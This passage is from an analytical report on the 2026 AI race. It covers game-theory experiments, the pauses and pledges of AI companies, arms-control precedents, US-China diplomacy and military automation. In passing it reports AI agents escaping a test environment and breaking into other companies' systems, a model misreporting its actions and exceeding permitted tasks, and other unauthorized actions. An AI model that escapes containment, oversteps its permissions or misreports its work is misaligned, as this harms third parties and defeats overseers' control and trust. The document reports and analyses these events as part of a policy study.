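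Because all the players advise the United States, the script determines China's behaviour. The exercise can show what makes American advisers open to a deal, but not whether China would accept or keep one. It also starts with China already racing, which makes acceleration look more urgent than it would if both countries were still deciding. Two hours is also a short time for people to change their minds or build trust.

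In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams of people play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years came to believe that AI races destabilise the simulated world and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also saw players struggle to reconcile the interests of companies with those of governments.

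Those lessons are plausible, but they are the impressions of people who ran the games, not measured rates of racing or cooperation. The outcome of a tabletop game also depends heavily on its rules. If the rules make catastrophe likely for teams that race, cooperation will look crucial however the players behave. The strategies players try and the points where their negotiations fail are better evidence than the game's outcome.

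### How the players compare with the formal models

Human players in the race game responded to a rival's unsafe moves with their own, much as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accelerate when a rival does. But the players did not respond reliably, and a threat deters less when it is carried out only some of the time. They also responded without knowing why the rival had made an unsafe move, so a mistake could have set off a series of unsafe moves.

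The players differed most from the models in how they responded to danger. In the evolutionary model of the same game, 99 per cent of choices are unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 per cent and 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. Among the human players, the corresponding shares were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. Domingos and Han could bring the model closer to the data only by assuming that players had a very weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switched at random. If governments responded to danger as these players did, better evidence that AI is dangerous would not produce the sharp change from racing to restraint that the stag-hunt models predict at a threshold.

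The experiments also gave little support to the idea in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that competitors who are behind take more risks. In the human experiment, this tendency appeared only after both players had been safe. GPT-5-nano was more often unsafe when it was behind in races with three to five companies, but the pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive who liked risk. The reversal may arise partly because each unsafe choice moves a company towards the front.

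Language models in GT-HarmBench came closest to game theory's predictions when they saw only payoffs, choosing the equilibrium move in prisoner's dilemmas 91 per cent of the time on average. They cooperated far more when a story about weapons or elections replaced the numbers. Adding the numbers to the story lowered the share of best joint outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken by about 11 percentage points. Describing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma may therefore make an AI adviser more inclined to recommend defecting. These experiments did not test whether the description affects human officials in the same way.

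The choice of game also affected the language models' behaviour less than theory suggests. Five of the fifteen models cooperated less often in the stag hunts than in the prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2 reached the best joint outcome in 59 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 31 per cent of the stag hunts. Changing the payoffs to turn a race into a stag hunt would not be enough to restrain players like these.

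RAND's expert players behaved more like the players in the formal models than the online players did. They disagreed about how the danger compares with the value of winning, as players in the LessWrong model would. They had all read the same intelligence about China, so more information about its plans would not have settled the disagreement.

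## What AI companies said and did about slowing down

The players in those experiments had little at stake, but in 2026 the leading AI companies faced a similar choice involving enormous sums of money. Within six months, some of them went from asking for a way to slow down to slowing parts of their own work, while they kept releasing stronger models.

### What the companies said

On 3 June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. A day later, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think Anthropic's call was genuine. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to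 keep going full speed ahead".

The employee statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. When Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August, it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI employees therefore risked very little by signing, and the statement did not commit anyone to anything. The signatures are poor evidence of what the companies would give up, though they are good evidence that many people who build these systems are worried.

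By September the warnings were more specific. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet.

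The essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common limits with their governments' help. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Sharma (2026) collected the replies in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Altman agreed that the industry had to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and again suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to his proposal for a standards body. Of the three, only Altman made a promise about his own company that outsiders could later check. Sharma lists no reply from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, though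 Meta employees signed the July statement.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They gave no number or date for the limits.

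In the same statement, OpenAI said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, which is the kind of problem stag-hunt models describe. As a small remedy, it proposed publishing how its models' perplexity changes over time. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the nearest thing it has to a model's IQ. Rivals could then see roughly how fast OpenAI is moving, but they would learn little about how careful it is being.

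### How much danger they expect

Company heads' estimates of the chance of disaster, such as Amodei's 25 per cent, do not show how dangerous they think their own companies' AI is. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and that developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small. Someone who believes this could put the general risk at 25 per cent and the risk from their own AI far lower, and would then have the "saviour premium" that Tan describes.

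Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He evidently does not think a one-in-four chance of catastrophe justifies that conclusion. Estimates like these are easy to give and almost impossible to refute, because they don't specify what counts as disaster, when it would happen or whether anyone slows down first. The warning about the internet is more informative because it covers a period that ends in September 2027 and could turn out to be wrong.

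Public opinion can also affect a company's payoffs, through its customers, its recruits and the laws that voters support. In one poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, but that answer does not show how much progress they would give up to reduce those risks. Some customers may reward a company for taking a stand. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it refused demands from the Pentagon. But those demands were about how the military could use Anthropic's models, and customers may be less enthusiastic about a company whose models are weaker than its rivals'.

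### What the companies did

Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* describes an interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Anthropic released Claude once a rival had started the race. Amodei thinks the delay gave the world a few months. Anthropic's behavior matches what stag-hunt models would predict for a player that hoped its rival would hold back and then learned that it had not.

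In the summer of 2026, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, an accident of its own, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The new monitoring systems needed roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

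In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. It then suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before going back. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

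In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost". On 28 September it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had sometimes misreported what it had done in tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI announced the cancellation shortly before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want a new product to offer.

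Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. It had pushed back pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

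Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, some of them senior team leaders, were to follow. In the formal models, competition discourages this kind of shift from speed to safety more than any other choice. Some of the work also protects the company, which said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

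Anthropic's other new rule concerns recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not let that model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. The 14-day rule allows at most 26 generations of models a year, far more than anyone trains now. If a generation takes six months, stopping all work for two weeks would lengthen it by about 8 per cent, and the actual delay would be shorter because people and older models could keep working. If AI cut a generation to one month, the same stop would lengthen it by nearly half. The rule therefore restrains Anthropic very little today, but it would matter much more if AI greatly sped up its own development, as Amodei fears.

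The most useful evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, Anthropic let outsiders publish a finding that its models were improving faster, which is awkward for a company that has called for a slower pace.

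METR's estimate also gives a sense of scale. If a company whose progress has doubled in speed stops all work for six weeks in a year, it still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the old speed. Anthropic delayed only one training run, so it probably lost less.

### What they released in the meantime

Slowing down and pressing ahead alternated through the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
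|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause |
| 1 September | Anthropic discloses its own pauses |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
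| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its pretraining delay |

The three companies kept overtaking one another, which to an outsider looks like an ordinary race. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) reports their scores on a general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's best model in September scored about 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then reached 60 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and cost customers 20 per cent less per word than its predecessor.

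If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's customers got their new model two to seven weeks later than the company had planned. The delay was short, but it was still a sacrifice in a market where the lead changes every few weeks.

Releases are an imperfect measure of restraint, however. Companies train models well before they sell them, so the autumn's releases mostly reflect decisions made before Anthropic's delay, which would show up in the products of 2027. A company can also withhold a model from the public and still use it for research. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by keeping Mythos, the model that finds security flaws, from the public between February and June. Withholding it gave rivals a chance to catch up in the market but did not necessarily slow the development of later models.

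### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI was also keeping a promise when it paused in August. In its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to how dangerous a model could be, it had committed to pausing development if a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, posed that risk. A company that makes such a promise before it has the model will find it harder to justify not pausing later.

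Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again to cover training more fully.

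Anthropic made a larger change in early 2026. It had promised not to go beyond certain levels of capability until the matching safeguards were ready, unless a rival went ahead without them. The new policy still provides for delay, but only for as long as Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors. A company two months ahead could spend two months making a dangerous model safer, and would then be free to continue. The delay announced in November fits this policy, since Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model at the time.

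These clauses follow the logic of the two-player models. If a rival is going to build a dangerous system anyway, one company's restraint may not prevent the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a similar threat keeps both firms pacing themselves, but each can see exactly what the other is doing. A real company has to judge whether a rival has gone ahead, and it has a strong financial interest in concluding that the rival has. If it judges wrongly and relaxes its safeguards, a second company can cite that as a reason to do the same.

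"They did it first" is also a poor reason if each company's system could cause a disaster by itself, because a second careless developer would add to the danger.

### The race to the top

Amodei justifies building frontier AI at all as part of a "race to the top", in which a careful company uses competition to make the others more careful. The company publishes safety methods that others can adopt and attracts people who want to work somewhere responsible. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

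Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators, and within days OpenAI promised to do the same, a good example of one company following another. Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence on the others, it also speeds up the field by staying ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and it draws its rivals into both races. He believes the industry's best safety practices are still far from good enough, so spreading them does not make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still get others to improve, which weakens the argument that Anthropic needs to lead. The recruiting method could also mislead, since candidates who want to fit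 in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think it wants to hear about.

Armstrong's model supports part of this objection. When capabilities are public, a careful new team that draws level with the leader makes the race more dangerous, because the leader can no longer take the same precautions without risking falling behind. The new team would have to change its rivals' behavior enough to outweigh this added danger. So far, rivals have copied practices that take little time, such as giving evaluators access, and it is too early to tell whether any will copy a six-week delay.

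Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 pause letter, blames the companies for the race they now say they cannot leave. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei now wants legislation, though Tegmark could reply that it would have been easier to pass before so much money was at stake.

### Caution, marketing and protection from competitors

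Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches observes that the company's warnings keep coming close to a product launch or a financial event, and that the second essay came out 11 days after the listing, but admits it cannot prove anyone planned this. A warning could also easily fall close to such an event by chance. Between 22 September and 19 November, Anthropic released two sets of models, published its prospectus and listed its shares, so no day in that period was more than 17 days from one of those events.

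Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory. In it, on 26 October, the company had disclosed the delay as a risk that could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin.

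The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Investors may have liked the delay, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day because it was joining widely followed indexes. If investors do reward caution, slowing down costs a company less than the industry claims, which would make restraint easier even if the company's motive were purely commercial.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, suspects that frontier labs instead want regulation in order to keep out competitors. He argues that labs able to afford large legal teams would write the rules aimed at them and shut everyone else out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is consistent with both that motive and a sincere one. Wanting to keep out competitors may explain why a company wants a law, but it cannot explain why a company would delay its own training before any law exists, because that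 gives competitors time to catch up.

Real caution is the most natural explanation for the cancelled release and the transfer of senior staff. But some people who worked at Anthropic thought it was not cautious enough. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

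A developer whose agents break into other companies can also expect lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators, so it would want to pause and fix its security even if no rival slowed down. The summer pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would make a sacrifice for everyone's safety. The November delay is a better test because no incident prompted it, but Anthropic was using part of the time to protect its model weights from theft, which is also in its own interest.

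### Cause and effect

The order of events makes it doubtful that the July statement caused the summer pauses, although Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry gave it credit. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, a week before the statement came out, and had restricted its models immediately after the incident. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level, which triggered its earlier promise to pause. The statement may have affected how long the pauses lasted, or encouraged the companies to describe them as "pacing", but both companies had ample reason to pause without it.

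It is even harder to tell whether one company's restraint affected another's. Gan's model predicts that when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. Google's four releases in about a month do not refute this, because nobody knows how many it would have made if OpenAI and Anthropic had not paused. The companies also learned of the same dangers at the same time, so they might have slowed down for that reason rather than in response to one another.

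The record refutes the strongest version of the companies' excuse, that no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended important work for weeks without an agreement, and in November they still had the two highest-scoring models of the three companies. Neither has accepted a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders. Amodei puts the usual gap between American labs at a few months, so a six-week delay uses up a large part of a lead without necessarily losing it. If the January date slips while a rival pulls ahead, Anthropic will have to choose between its standards and its position, and its embedded evaluators will be able to see which it chooses.

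## What states and militaries have done, in earlier arms races and with AI

OpenAI and Anthropic can delay their own work, but only governments can bind a foreign rival or a military. Governments have tried to restrain nuclear weapons, missiles and biological weapons, and biologists once tried to restrain their own research. Because these four cases were hand-picked, they cannot show how often restraint works, but they do show what it depended on.

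### Four earlier cases

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the countries that had them promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear powers could grow enormously within a decade, but it did not. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) counts about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have. Stafford and Trager think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason why Egypt never built a bomb and why Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil. Many other countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally.

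Ukraine also received a written assurance in 1994 that Russia would respect its borders, and Russia has since invaded it twice. A government asked by a stronger rival to give up a powerful technology is likely to remember that.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by visiting nuclear sites and accounting for the material there. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme largely at sites it had not declared, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. But the great majority of members that promised not to build nuclear weapons have kept that promise for more than half a century, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining.

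The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles only when each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In 1972 they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They also agreed to build almost no defences against missiles, because defences on one side would have driven the other to build more missiles to get through them. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to hide them. When the Soviet Union built a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, the United States found it by satellite, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach.

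The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile and their arsenals kept growing through the 1970s. A 1987 treaty went further and abolished a class of land-based missiles. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and each let the other's inspectors into its bases.

None of these limits is still in force. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019, when it accused Russia of cheating. New START, the last agreement limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. According to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), President Trump has since urged Xi Jinping to join three-way arms control talks with Russia. In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported, the three leaders jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear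 war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their promise set no limits on weapons. Still, the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to this than any treaty.

Restraint on germ weapons began in 1969, when President Richard Nixon unilaterally ended the American programme to develop them. His advisers saw little use for such weapons in a country that had nuclear ones, and feared that they would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned germ weapons for every country that joined, but it did not provide for inspectors.

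The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. The convention is still in force, and no country openly claims to have germ weapons.

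In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, all of them did. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government's main funder of medical research turned these rules into guidelines in 1976, which it could enforce by withdrawing money, and relaxed them as years passed without an accident. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the meeting with keeping the research from getting ahead of what scientists understood about its safety. It adds that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. The biologists had hardly any commercial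 rivals in 1975, since Genentech, the company that began the biotechnology industry, was founded in 1976.

### What restraint depended on

In most of these cases, those who held back gave up little. The United States gave up germ weapons it thought it did not need, the superpowers capped arsenals that were already large enough to destroy each other, and the biologists lost a few months. Where governments expected a weapon to decide wars, they built it first and negotiated limits afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the first missile limits 15 years after the first intercontinental missile. This is discouraging for AI, because the people who want an agreement on superintelligence want it in place before anyone builds such a system.

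In the spring of 1972, the Soviet government signed both the missile limits and the Biological Weapons Convention. It largely kept to the limits on launchers but broke the ban on germ weapons on an enormous scale. The difference reflects how easily each agreement could be checked, not goodwill. Satellites could see the launchers, but a tank for growing anthrax can pass for one that makes vaccine. Germ weapons also had no agreed number that either side could count.

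The missile freeze also pushed competition into areas it didn't limit, such as the number of warheads, which grew. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could similarly lead developers to put more effort into getting better models from the same amount of computing.

Offering something in return also helped. Stafford and Trager use a model to explain why a leader might do better to offer knowledge than money. A leader who pays a laggard to stay out of a race has no reason to keep paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word. The bargain can survive even if neither side can see everything the other does. But when first place is worth a great deal, the bargain works only if the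 gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too large, the laggard cannot force the leader to make a deal.

Hunter Ash objects that building superintelligence is the same act as using it. This objection applies most strongly to the missile limits as a precedent. Each superpower could keep thousands of missiles while the other still felt fairly safe, because the missiles did no damage until somebody launched them. A superintelligent system might escape, or win a contest for its owner, with no later decision that a rival could deter. A small version of this problem occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face.

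The objection has less force against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its members to acquire a weapon at all. But that treaty depends on a difference inspectors can measure. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. No such measurement separates an AI model that repairs software from one that breaks into it. Stafford and Trager also point out that a country already able to destroy its enemy gains little from being able to do it twice, whereas more capable AI may keep bringing new advantages, so an AI race has no natural stopping point.

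But training an AI system takes months and happens in large data centres, and a developer can test the model along the way and stop, as OpenAI did in August. A government would therefore have time to hold back, or to persuade a rival to, though it would have much less if AI came to do most of the research.

### The American and Chinese positions

The Chinese and American governments were committed to winning years before the present alarm about AI. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2021 a commission set up by Congress declared that the United States must win the competition. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump refused. He said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

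Trump explained his reasons more fully two weeks later, after Xi's state visit to Washington. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported that Trump told journalists the United States would not slow down, because that would weaken its advantage over China. When asked about working more closely with China, he said he would rather not, because the United States was so far ahead and those in the lead do not share. He has also dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax.

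As in the LessWrong model, a president who is confident of winning and thinks the danger is invented has no reason to want a pause, even one that China would certainly keep. More trust between the countries would not change his mind, but evidence of danger might.

By November, Trump and his government had become more willing to talk about AI's dangers, but not to slow its development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump described AI as almost entirely good but with some bad elements that need very careful management, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also said in the speech that the United States would not allow regulation that could control or restrain the technology. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should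 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. *Global Times*, which the Communist Party controls, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* also reported that China was less keen on pacing than the American companies were, because pacing could hold back Chinese AI.

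The suspicion has some basis in Amodei's proposal. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to limit chip sales to it, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. To a Chinese official, this could easily look like a pause that preserves the American lead. Judging by the moratorium model, a laggard would like that kind of pause least. Stafford and Trager's bargain also requires giving the laggard something in return, and Amodei's plan offers little.

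But a newspaper's attack on an American executive is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept in a negotiation. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The United States has never offered to slow down if China does, so nobody has tested how much China would agree to.

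### The incident hotline

The September visit produced one agreement about AI. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this agreement seventh of eight. The White House described the same arrangement but called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

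Governments could use such a channel to warn each other that a rogue AI is loose, or that one of their own systems has done something a rival might mistake for an attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes how an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

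The usual model for the AI channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) says they are open around the clock. They mostly exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so their staff know what counts as news and what to do with it. The AI channel has no such established practice so far. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out the day before the Shenzhen summit began that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert.

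A government that reports an escaped model also reveals to its rival how capable the model is and how poor its own security was, so it may report only what the rival would notice anyway. Soviet officials lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for 13 years, and an honest account would have exposed their whole biological weapons programme. The hotline could prevent an accident from starting a war, but it gives neither country a reason to build AI more slowly.

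Regular talks about incidents might still lead to something more, because officials may come to agree on what a dangerous model is, and any treaty would need that agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability between the countries last longer. ABC News, which carried the report, noted that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

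### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
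- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The Accord is a single page and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signers accept that it may make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law later, according to a passage quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

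None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may build the next one. At the signing, Trump described a contest with "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place. The Accord could still help with a problem OpenAI raised in November, that it does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If every company had a competent auditor, each could worry less that the others were cutting corners. But each company brings in its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, and none of the four layers includes sharing the results with competitors.

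The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to a Canadian government list published by the Turkish outlet A Haber, it was signed by Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and by ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibility for everyone involved and a system of early warnings. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

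The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. The British and Japanese leaders took part in the launch, but their countries are not among the six. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) noted that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Of the four leading American developers outside Meta, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Call, so the two companies that had already slowed down made the most promises. The six governments can regulate what companies sell in their countries, but nearly all the most capable models are trained outside their jurisdiction. Their best hope is to write standards that the larger powers later find convenient to adopt.

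### Why speed pushes people out of combat decisions

Armies face a race to automate attacks that has little to do with superintelligence. If an enemy's drones can pick a target and attack within seconds, a force whose drones wait for an officer's approval may lose them before the officer responds. Each side then has a reason to stop requiring approval, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Jamming adds to the pressure, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval.

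For decades, navies have defended warships with guns that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. Such weapons also make mistakes too fast for people to catch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American jet for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

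Haste is most dangerous with nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms control officials treat that agreement as only a starting point, because AI could also enter the systems that detect attacks and advise commanders. A president may then make the final decision but depend on AI for all the information behind it. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

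### AI targeting in the Iran war

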